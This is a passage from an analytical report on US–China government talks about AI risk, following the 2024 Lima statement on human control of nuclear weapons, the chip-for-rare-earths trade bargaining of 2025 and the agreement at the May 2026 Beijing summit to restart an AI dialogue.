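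It is unclear why China accepted this proposal, and Sullivan declined to speak for it. China gave up little by accepting, at any rate. RSIS cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese warheads in early 2024 against 3,708 in the American stockpile. A country so far behind has little wish to discuss numbers, but the Lima sentence did not cover them. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, from risk reduction, which covers ways of avoiding mistakes. The principle was also familiar in Beijing, since Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had accepted it by that spring.

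### What the statement binds

The statement is political, so a later president on either side could depart from it without breaking a treaty. The presidents signed nothing, each government published its own text, and the operative words affirm a "need" but contain no promise. The statement does not define human control, and it sets up no procedure for complaints and no body to hear them.

The Lima statement is also narrower than some descriptions of it. The Los Angeles Times called it an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, and Camp and Bachman summarised it as a joint agreement to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The text covers only the decision to use the weapons, in a sentence that does not name AI and relies on the rest of the paragraph for that context. Command and control includes much else, such as the sensors that detect an attack, the software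 that judges whether the warning is real, and the options that staff put before a leader. An AI system could do all of that work and leave a human to approve the result in a few minutes without either government contradicting what it said in Lima.

US policy already went further than the statement, because it also covered the steps leading up to a decision on nuclear use. Since 2022, the policy had been to keep a human involved in every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* pointed out that Washington had written a prohibition into a national security memorandum only a month before Lima. The statement therefore changed nothing in practice for the United States, and its value to Washington was that China had agreed to it.

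MacCarthy and Schonander go further, arguing that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. In their view, each wanted human control for its own reasons, and the negotiation concerned "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". This seems mostly right and is compatible with Sullivan's year of hard bargaining, because a government can find a policy easy to follow and still be reluctant to announce it beside a rival. But it may slightly understate how much the promise committed each side to. A state that feared a first strike on its leaders would have some reason to automate retaliation, and the country with the smaller arsenal has more cause for that fear.

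The statement could do without verification for the same reason. If each side would keep humans in charge anyway, neither loses by being unable to check the other. An agreement that required either country to give up something it wanted would need verification. Checking compliance with this statement would be extremely difficult. An inspector would have to see inside the other country's nuclear command system, which is among its most closely guarded secrets, and assess software that its owner could alter the next day. Even then, the inspector would learn only that a person had to approve a launch, not how freely that person could disagree with the machine. Sullivan makes the general point that missiles and warheads have signatures that can be detected and counted, whereas algorithms and their full capabilities are much harder to pin down.

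### A result from the top

Sullivan's year of negotiation began before the Geneva meeting, so the meeting was probably not the source of the statement. It may still have helped by showing that officials could discuss AI without a dispute that damaged other business.

Unlike the AI channel, the Lima meeting had a fixed date, staffs on both sides who needed something to announce, and the authority of the two presidents. That authority counts for a great deal in Beijing. In August, Wang had told Sullivan that the guidance of the two heads of state was the key to keeping relations on track. The delegations in Geneva were mid-level and had no power to bargain. This gives some support to the contingent explanation, because summits depend on calendars and on who holds office, and so will progress in any channel tied to them.

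The subject of the Lima statement favours the structural explanation. The presidents agreed on the part of the AI agenda that required neither country to give up any chips, models or military advantage. They repeated their positions on export controls, and the December rules followed sixteen days later. The statement is good evidence that the two governments could agree on a shared danger despite their rivalry, but it gives little reason to think that leaders could have settled the questions that had stalled the Geneva talks.

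The leaders' statement also could not replace a dialogue. Someone would still have had to define human control, decide whether it covered warning systems, and bring in the other nuclear powers. Sullivan hoped the statement would be a foundation for this, but he said that he was not predicting further steps and that China would have to choose them. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* reported at the time that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. In April 2025, Camp and Bachman still recommended that Washington open an official dialogue on military AI to build on the statement.

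By then the decision was up to another administration. A reporter in Lima had asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, and Sullivan had answered, "No, obviously not."

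## 2025: a new US administration and talks about trade instead

Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, and American and Chinese officials are not known to have held a session on AI that year. AI Safety in China found no formal discussion of AI risks between the two governments from the Lima agreement until the Beijing summit of May 2026. Their trade negotiators did hold five rounds of talks between May and October 2025, and the presidents met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. AI came up in those talks mainly through chips, which the negotiators bargained over along with tariffs and rare-earth magnets.

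### The people who had run the channel

Tarun Chhabra, who had led the American delegation in Geneva with Seth Center, became head of national security policy at the AI company Anthropic. He had also led the development of US policy on export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. The Chinese delegates had complained about those controls in Geneva.

According to Lawfare, a purge in April 2025 removed Trump's own senior director for technology at the National Security Council (NSC) and several other officials, including the head of the National Security Agency, after outside activists had begun vetting the staff. On 1 May Trump removed the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, and his deputy, and gave Waltz's job to the secretary of state, Marco Rubio. Three weeks later, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Downsizes National Security Council in Latest Staff Cuts* (2025)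 reported a restructuring that could halve the council, from which Sullivan had negotiated with Wang Yi.

The State Department had hired Center to build up a new office for critical and emerging technology. In July 2025 the department fired all five of the office's civil servants, though some Foreign Service officers stayed on, according to Cybersecurity Dive. FedScoop's *State Department layoffs cut science, tech offices deeper than anticipated* reported that the department had told Congress it would close the office and move the work to its cyber bureau, but it laid off staff in that bureau on the same day and began to break it up. Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador who had spoken in June 2024 of continuing the AI talks, had led the cyber bureau. Merry Walker, a diplomat who had worked in the technology office, told FedScoop that she saw some logic in merging overlapping teams but was surprised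 that the department had cut its AI staff when the White House was about to publish an AI plan.

The July layoffs came too late to explain why the talks didn't resume in the first half of the year, though they made a restart harder. The Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, was still in place, but by the summer it had no obvious American counterpart on AI.

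### A new American policy on AI

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. The order had required companies training the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Some Chinese specialists had correctly expected that it would not survive the election. On 23 January Trump signed a replacement that aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI and called for an action plan.

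Vice President JD Vance explained the new approach to other governments on 11 February, at a summit in Paris that continued the series begun at Bletchley. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he said, according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He had come to talk about opportunity, and he said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported that his main target was European regulation. Chinese vice premier Zhang Guoqing, also at the summit, said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI.

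Vance did not mention China or DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled American investors a few weeks earlier. But CBS News reported that he warned "hostile foreign adversaries" against using AI to rewrite history, watch people and censor speech. In the fuller extract in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he also accused some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their militaries. The new administration had kept the American complaint in Geneva about Chinese "misuse" of AI but dropped the other half of the Geneva agenda, the safety of advanced systems.

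The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It describes a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI that the United States has to win. In the chapter on international policy, the administration calls for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It also wants officials to explore features that would reveal where advanced chips are, add controls on the components of chipmaking machines, and press allies to adopt American restrictions, with tariffs if necessary.

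The chapter does not propose talks with China, though the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) does warn that frontier models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. It argues that because the United States is ahead, the risks in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. The Biden team could have used the same argument to justify the Geneva meeting. The Trump administration instead assigned the response to American agencies, companies and allies. Government testers were to examine Chinese models for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and to measure how the competition was going.

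### China's plans for global governance

Three days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. Reuters reported that Li warned AI might become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies, and listed a shortage of AI chips among the obstacles to progress. China's foreign ministry said it was considering Shanghai as the headquarters, and the organisation opened there a year later.

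The conference also published the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). Most of the points concern development, such as data centres, shared data, open-source software, and help for poorer countries. The tenth, on safety, calls for timely risk assessment, rules graded by level of risk, a system for testing models, and shared information and emergency response when something goes wrong. The plan treats the United Nations (UN) as the "main channel", as the Chinese delegates had in Geneva, and supports a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI. It also encourages leading AI countries to recognise each other's safety assessments and to set up joint laboratories, which recall the joint research that Chinese delegates had reportedly proposed in Geneva.

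Just Security noted that the Chinese plan avoids naming the United States or any other country. Beijing could therefore present itself as the more cooperative power without making an offer that Washington might refuse. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compared the two documents and found that the American one treats partners mostly as customers or obstacles. The Chinese plan was still no substitute for bilateral talks, since a UN dialogue open to every member would be a poor place for two rivals to discuss how to handle an accident between them.

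Beijing does not seem to have asked publicly for the official AI talks to resume. The thirteen points do not mention the talks. On 29 July, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun listed the results of the Shanghai conference and, later in the briefing, answered a question about that week's trade talks by telling reporters to stay tuned. The ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025), does not connect the two subjects. In September, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu helped launch the UN dialogue in New York and spoke there of every country's equal right to develop AI. The clearest Chinese call to revive the Track 1 talks came from a scholar, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, at Davos in January 2026. Chinese officials may have asked in private, but no participant has said so.

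China was willing to hold such talks with other governments. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Chinese and British officials met in Beijing for an AI dialogue on 20 May 2025. The Chinese side included the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, all of which had been in Geneva, but this time the director-general of the foreign ministry's arms control department chaired the talks. Beijing therefore did not automatically give bilateral AI talks to a regional department, which strengthens Geopolitechs' reading of its choice for Geneva.

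### Five rounds of trade talks

Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods in February and March, citing fentanyl, and far more steeply in April. China retaliated each time, until tariffs reached 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American goods. China also began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, which American carmakers and arms manufacturers need.

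Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the negotiations that followed. They first met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May, almost exactly a year after the AI delegations had met there. They agreed to suspend most of the new tariffs for ninety days. They also issued a joint statement, which the AI delegations had not attempted. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) called it the first joint statement on trade in many years.

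The truce began to fail within weeks, mainly because of disputes over technology. Washington thought China was releasing rare earths too slowly. Beijing objected to new American guidance that restricted the use of Huawei's AI chips, even inside China. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, the United States then added controls on jet engines, ethane and chip-design software, and Rubio announced that he would revoke Chinese students' visas. Trump and Xi spoke by phone on 5 June and agreed to send their negotiators to London.

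The London round, on 9 and 10 June, produced a framework under which each side would ease some of its restrictions. China's Commerce Ministry said later that month that it would approve eligible export applications and that the United States would lift "a series of restrictive measures", according to Fortune (2025). By 3 July Washington had dropped the curbs on chip-design software, weeks after imposing them. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* described this as an early hint that technology controls had become negotiable.

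The two sides met in Stockholm at the end of July and prepared to extend the truce, which Trump did in August. They met again in Madrid in mid-September and discussed tariffs and the future of TikTok, the video app that Congress had ordered its Chinese owner to sell. Fortune (2025) reported that China had just opened investigations into the American chip industry.

The talks broke down a second time before the last round. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies, which brought in thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. Chinese officials were to review case by case any export application connected with AI that had potential military uses. China was now restricting its own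 supplies as the United States had restricted chips. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. Bessent and He settled the outline of a deal in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, leaving their presidents to confirm it.

### The H20 licences

Nvidia's H20 chip is the clearest example of how AI entered these negotiations. Nvidia designed it for Chinese customers after the October 2023 rules blocked its earlier chips for that market. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training large models but runs existing models well. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia warned investors that this could cost it up to $5.5 billion.

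Members of Congress asked Bessent in June whether the administration planned to ease controls on advanced chips as part of the trade agreement. He denied any "quid pro quo" and said the government had "done just the opposite", citing the H20 restriction. A month later, the administration told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales. Bessent then described the restriction as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Washington had promised China that the sales would resume as part of "the magnets deal", according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025).

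It is unclear whether the administration meant to use the H20 as a bargaining chip from the start. Bessent may have described it that way in July to present a retreat as a strategy. Nvidia had also lobbied hard. Rhodium Group notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, days before the reversal, and says the company went from being the main target of the controls to the main influence on them. Either way, two cabinet members had told the public that China could get an AI chip restriction lifted by making concessions.

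Officials also offered a strategic argument for selling. Lutnick said on CNBC that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", and Bessent worried about Huawei exporting Chinese AI infrastructure to emerging economies, according to Fortune (2025). On this view, a ban would push Chinese companies towards Huawei and help it improve. Rhodium doubted the plan would work, because the Chinese government was trying to end its dependence on American technology and knew what Washington was hoping for.

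In August, Trump announced an unusual condition for these chip sales in China: Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the US government 15 per cent of the revenue. Bessent thought the arrangement could be a "model" for other industries (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Bessent says unusual Nvidia, AMD revenue-sharing deal could be a 'model'*). The arrangement is difficult to reconcile with the original purpose of the controls, because paying the US Treasury did nothing to reduce the danger if the chips would help the Chinese military. If they would not, the restriction had been unnecessary.

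On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had been part of the Geneva delegation, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip. Chinese officials also discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia denied that the chip had any hidden means of access. Each government had now officially complained that the other's AI products might be dangerous, but they had no forum where technical staff could examine the complaints.

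The officials who defended the H20 sales cited magnets, market share and revenue, and did not publicly ask China for any commitment on the safety of the models that Chinese companies would run on the chips. American officials had refused to bargain over chips in the 2024 AI talks, but a year later their successors traded access to chips for access to minerals. In December Trump went further and said he would allow sales of the H200, a considerably more powerful Nvidia chip, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds.

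Officials now admitted in public that the export limits could change, but Washington still withheld Nvidia's best chips and the machines needed to make them. In October an unofficial group of American and Chinese experts on the digital economy concluded in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) that the Trump administration had "generally continued" Biden's policies, including the restrictions on some AI chips.

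### Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October, their first in-person meeting since 2019. The Chinese readout, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), mentions AI once. Xi said that there was "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration and telecom fraud, money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, and that the responsible departments should strengthen dialogue and exchanges.

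These were Xi's remarks, not an agreement. The agreement recorded in the readout covers "economic, trade, energy and other fields", more contacts between the two peoples, and regular meetings. MLex's *Xi, Trump agree to deepen economic ties, advance trade consensus* (2025) reported that both sides agreed to expand exchanges on AI, which goes further than the readout. The readout records no reply by Trump on AI.

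The White House fact sheet of 1 November, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), covers soybeans, shipping, fentanyl and tariffs in detail but does not mention AI or an AI dialogue. China agreed to suspend its October controls on rare earths and to issue general licences for several minerals, including the gallium, germanium and antimony it had stopped selling to the United States in December 2024. The United States agreed to cut its fentanyl tariff by ten percentage points and to suspend the new rule on subsidiaries for a year. Chips appear only in Chinese promises to drop investigations of American chip companies and to let a factory in China resume exports of older, simpler chips. Trump told reporters after the meeting that he and Xi had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time.

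Xi's sentence was the closest Beijing came in 2025 to asking for AI talks, and it was a mild request. He grouped AI with crime and disease, problems on which governments cooperate even when they disagree on other issues, much as the Chinese readout from Woodside had grouped it with climate change. But Trump's administration had spent the year dismissing AI safety as a subject for diplomacy, and Trump might have publicly refused a more direct request.

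### The trade talks and the missing AI talks

Trade probably crowded out AI to some extent in the autumn, when the presidents had only one meeting and a long list of grievances. The same small group of senior officials handled most of the relationship, the truce nearly collapsed twice, and neither side had much reason to add a difficult subject to fragile negotiations. But trade does not seem to fully explain why AI was left out.

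But the order of events suggests that the trade conflict was not the main cause. The second round had lapsed before Trump took office. Sullivan found the incoming team uninterested before the tariffs began, and Vance gave his speech two months before they peaked. China also had time for talks, since it held its dialogue with Britain nine days after the first trade round. Even with calm trade relations, the new administration probably would not have sent a delegation in the spring of 2025 to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

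The year also helps to show how much the chip dispute mattered. If it had been the only thing blocking the AI talks, Washington's willingness to bargain in July should have helped to reopen them, but the talks did not resume. This favours the contingent explanation, because what was missing seems to have been American interest, which had changed with the administration. The evidence is weak, though, because the United States had relaxed its rules on a chip it regarded as second-rate, and China still could not buy the chips it most wanted.

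The trade talks did more to help a later AI dialogue than to prevent one. They gave the two governments a pair of negotiators who knew each other and, unlike the mid-level officials in Geneva, had their presidents' authority. The trade talks also had deadlines, because each truce was due to expire, and involved concessions that both sides valued. At Busan, Trump said he looked forward to visiting China early the next year, and he invited Xi to the United States. Trump visited China in May 2026, and at that summit the presidents agreed to restart the AI talks. A week earlier, Bessent was already leading the American side of the proposed discussions, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026). The motive for restarting the AI talks came from new worries about what the latest models could do, not from the trade talks.

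Using the trade channel also made it harder for the United States to keep export controls out of the talks. The American delegates in Geneva could tell their Chinese counterparts that the controls were a matter of national security and therefore not up for discussion. Bessent could not make that argument as easily, because he had described one of the controls as a negotiating chip.

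## Beijing, May 2026: an agreement to start again

The trade truce gave Trump and Xi a reason to meet in Beijing, but AI risk was on their agenda because of an American company's announcement five weeks earlier.

### Claude Mythos and the banks

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that can let an intruder into a system. Unknown flaws are especially dangerous because nobody has repaired them, and a model that finds them is as useful to an attacker as to a defender. Anthropic therefore said it would not release Mythos to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their systems first. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point in the movement to restart the talks. Singer noted that Mythos and OpenAI's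 GPT-5.5 had uncovered flaws that experts had missed for decades, and expected Chinese models to have comparable abilities soon.

Bessent saw a threat to the financial system. He met the leaders of the largest American banks to discuss their weaknesses, and was alarmed enough to advise colleagues that the government should review new models, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. He also warned publicly that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale. Technology companies objected to reviews, and in early May the White House wrote to assure them that any review would be voluntary.

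At the time of the summit, the administration was preparing to discuss dangerous models with China but had not settled its own policy on them. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported differing views within the administration on how to handle highly capable models. David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, said that the country needed to start hardening its systems. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, insisted that nobody was proposing "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs".

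Chinese officials' view of Mythos also changed, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. They first saw it as American hype, or as a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies could build powerful hacking tools, withhold them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Anthropic had included no Chinese institution in Project Glasswing, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

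Sullivan, who had found Xi and Wang Yi much less worried than the Americans in 2023, told the Los Angeles Times that their urgency and their stake in the matter had "gone up". In Geneva, Chinese delegates could treat the dangers of advanced AI as theoretical, but that was harder once a model had found real flaws in software used around the world. Washington worried about who might get hold of such a model, while Beijing worried that the Americans already had one.

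### Washington before the summit

The Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that the two governments were considering official talks. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, they had in mind regular meetings on unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. Vice finance minister Liao Min had so far represented China opposite Bessent. On 10 May a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a "channel of communication" on AI like those it already had with China on other subjects, but had not decided how formal it should be. Fudan University, citing Reuters, reports that Trump's diplomatic team hoped such a channel would prevent accidental conflict. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in contact about the visit.

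Few people in Washington were pressing for more than that. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the think tank CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Some officials opposed any warming of relations, and Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* describes hawks in the administration working to undercut it in the weeks before Trump left. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale. The State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies over satellite images that had helped Iran, and Bessent's own department sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Sanctions take time to prepare, so some of these actions may not have been aimed at the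 summit.

The senators Semafor asked about the proposed talks did not divide along party lines either. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them but wanted details, and James Lankford, a Republican, supported them. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and thought talks would probably lead to the theft of intellectual property.

### What the leaders agreed

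Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. There are conflicting accounts of what he and Xi decided about AI, partly because the two governments spoke at different times and partly because American officials said more in interviews than the White House put in writing.

| Date | Who | What they said about AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May | Bessent, in a television interview | The two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices. |
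| 15 May | Guo Jiakun, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson | All parties should promote open and inclusive development of AI. |
| 15 May | Trump, on the way home | The leaders had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". |
| 17 May | White House fact sheet | Nothing |
| 19 May | Guo Jiakun | The presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue. |

Bessent gave the first account in a CNBC interview while the summit was still under way (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He described a protocol that would keep the strongest models away from non-state actors. He said American leadership in AI was "of utmost importance" and was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails at all.

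The next day, a journalist asked Guo whether the presidents had reached any outcomes on AI and how they planned to carry out such cooperation. Guo replied in one sentence that confirmed nothing (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026). His reply is only weak evidence that there was no agreement, because he was equally evasive that day about Boeing aircraft, farm goods and oil, and the White House announced the aircraft purchase two days later.

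The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May does not mention AI, an omission that is harder to explain. It covers rare earths, beef, poultry and aircraft, and announces two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, with a sentence on the purpose of each. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, written the following week, found no explicit mention of AI in either side's readout and called the discussion of AI and chips "surprisingly muted". According to AI Safety in China, however, Bessent counted the AI protocol among the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment.

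The clearest confirmation came from Beijing on 19 May, when the state broadcaster CCTV asked Guo about reports of an agreement on AI. He said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges on AI" and agreed to launch the dialogue (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). CSIS noted that China had given no time frame and that the United States had issued no similar statement.

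The evidence suggests that the leaders agreed to start a dialogue but settled almost nothing about it. The two governments were still preparing a first session that summer, and neither denied the agreement. Leaving a subject out of a readout doesn't prove that the leaders ignored it. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found that the Chinese texts omitted rare earths, on which the White House claimed commitments, while the White House omitted Taiwan, which Xi considered the most important issue. The fact sheet was addressed to American workers, farmers and industry, and an AI dialogue with China would not bring them sales. The White House may also have wanted to avoid provoking opponents of AI regulation at home, though no official has given that as a reason.

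The Chinese government had also been the only one to put the second round of talks in writing in August 2024. This time an American cabinet member had described the plan on television, but Guo and Bessent described its purpose differently. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance to benefit social progress, and did not mention hackers, terrorists or dangerous models. Bessent spoke almost entirely about those threats.

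Bessent's choice of subject had a diplomatic advantage, because both governments fear criminals and terrorists and a protocol against them would not require either to limit its own military or companies. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) makes this point, describing the choice as shifting attention from rivalry to a shared threat. It also identifies a less welcome ambition in Bessent's remark that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world.

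### What Beijing wanted

Several Chinese scholars published proposals around the time of the visit. They do not speak for the government, but AI Safety in China, which collected their views, notes that such writing helps to shape the debate there. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocity above all. Cai proposed that the two countries exchange safety incident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not accept "being folded passively" into review or compliance frameworks that the United States defined alone. Cai also wanted the talks limited to serious dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that Washington could not use safety as a reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

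Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrow exchanges, including exercises in which the two sides would work through an AI accident jointly or in parallel. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and by turning the principle of human control into detailed procedures. Sun considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wanted the two governments to agree on red lines instead. An essay from CICIR, a foreign policy institute in Beijing, cited Mythos as an example of how quickly AI risks were growing. These proposals overlap a good deal with what American advocates of talks wanted, and they include more on safety than the Chinese delegates offered in Geneva.

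Official and semi-official writing was more combative. On 1 June the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, but also accused "some people" in America of using AI as a weapon through investment restrictions, chip export controls and limits on cloud computing. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) described the commentary as one of Beijing's clearest statements yet of how AI fitted into the relationship. Trivium China, in *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026), interpreted it as attaching conditions to the talks. In Tian's account, however, the commentary attacked the controls without requiring Washington to lift them first. Wang Yi had similarly complained of American "suppression" in August 2024 but still agreed to a second round.

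Zhao (2026) reported that on 5 June Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for cooperation and said that AI should not become a field of confrontation between major powers. By 25 June People's Daily Online was accusing American institutions, companies and politicians, in *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (2026), of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers despite the presidents' agreement.

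Chips remained the main grievance, although the American position had softened. Reuters reported during the summit that the Commerce Department had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to about ten Chinese companies, each of which could buy up to 75,000. Nvidia had delivered none when Fudan University published its analysis on 25 May. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chips were not a major topic of the leaders' talks, while Trump said first that they had not come up and then that they had.

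CSIS and Fudan University disagree about who was holding up the H200 sales. CSIS blames Chinese restrictions on purchases. Fudan blames the American terms, which would give Washington a share of the revenue and send the chips through the United States for testing, where the Chinese feared that someone might tamper with them. Both explanations are probably right, since a government trying to build up its own chip industry has less reason to tolerate humiliating terms. Fudan concluded that China would not accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, and called the chip question the most "readily verifiable" test of each side's sincerity in the AI dialogue. American advocates of the dialogue wanted chips kept out of it.

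### The case for talking and the case against

Former American officials who had worked on China argued in July that talks would serve American security even if they produced no agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quoted Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. Chu said talking gave Washington "visibility into where China is going", including its failures, and asked how the United States could understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them, if it shut itself out. This argument may appeal to hawks, but it would give Chinese officials a good reason to say little in the talks.

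Singer's argument for the Carnegie Endowment depends more on what had changed since Geneva. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said that its results resembled his company's. Singer therefore thought both sides could now accept that the worst dangers were real. He wanted them to begin with how to test models, including how to organise red teams, which deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. He thought they should not exchange the prompts they use to draw out sensitive information or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, because that could spread the abilities they feared. He also rejected trading chips for safety promises.

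MacCarthy and Schonander agreed about chips and wanted no bargaining in the talks. Officials would tell each other how they assessed and reduced particular risks, and each government would then act for its own reasons. They called this "parallel", a word they borrowed from Matt Sheehan. They also advised the United States not to press China to abandon open-source models, because Beijing would see such pressure as a way of holding back its companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, wanted a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biological risks and military escalation, which MacCarthy and Schonander thought was more than the next phase of talks could deliver.

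The sceptics' most detailed historical argument appears in *AI Dialogue with China*, which the Washington think tank R Street published the week before the summit. It welcomes conversation but warns against signing anything, and it cites two earlier treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. Japan withdrew in 1934, leaving the other signatories with fleets designed around limits their rival no longer observed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that an AI agreement could fail in both ways, because nobody can measure a model's abilities as inspectors could measure a ship's tonnage, and a research programme that breaks an agreement looks the same as one that keeps it.

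The Soviet example supports the objection better than the naval treaty does. The treaty failed when one party openly left it, which is a risk with any agreement, whereas hidden cheating on AI could go undetected for years. But the objection applies to commitments, and Singer's proposal contains none. If American officials describe how they run red teams and their Chinese counterparts lie in return, the United States loses little. R Street praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow and supports channels for managing crises. It therefore disagrees less with Singer than with McGuire, who wanted the talks to aim eventually at modest constraints on both countries.

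R Street also objected to Bessent, arguing that the Treasury should not set technical standards for AI safety and that Beijing had already sent diplomats instead of engineers to Geneva. The concern about expertise is fair, but technical staff could serve under a leader who, like Bessent, had the president's authority.

Others feared that China would bargain well. The Los Angeles Times described a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by claiming to be behind, and cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cyber negotiations. Even at Anthropic, which had urged the administration to talk to China, some people worried that Beijing could use the talks to constrain American companies while they were ahead.

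### Four months without a session

Bessent had said in May that the talks could begin "within the next four to eight weeks", but they did not begin in that time. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cybersecurity reviews of the most advanced models before release, which gave American officials a policy to describe in any talks. Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards that the company had released that week. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from public use. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. Washington was now applying export controls to models as well as chips, which gave Beijing a new grievance.

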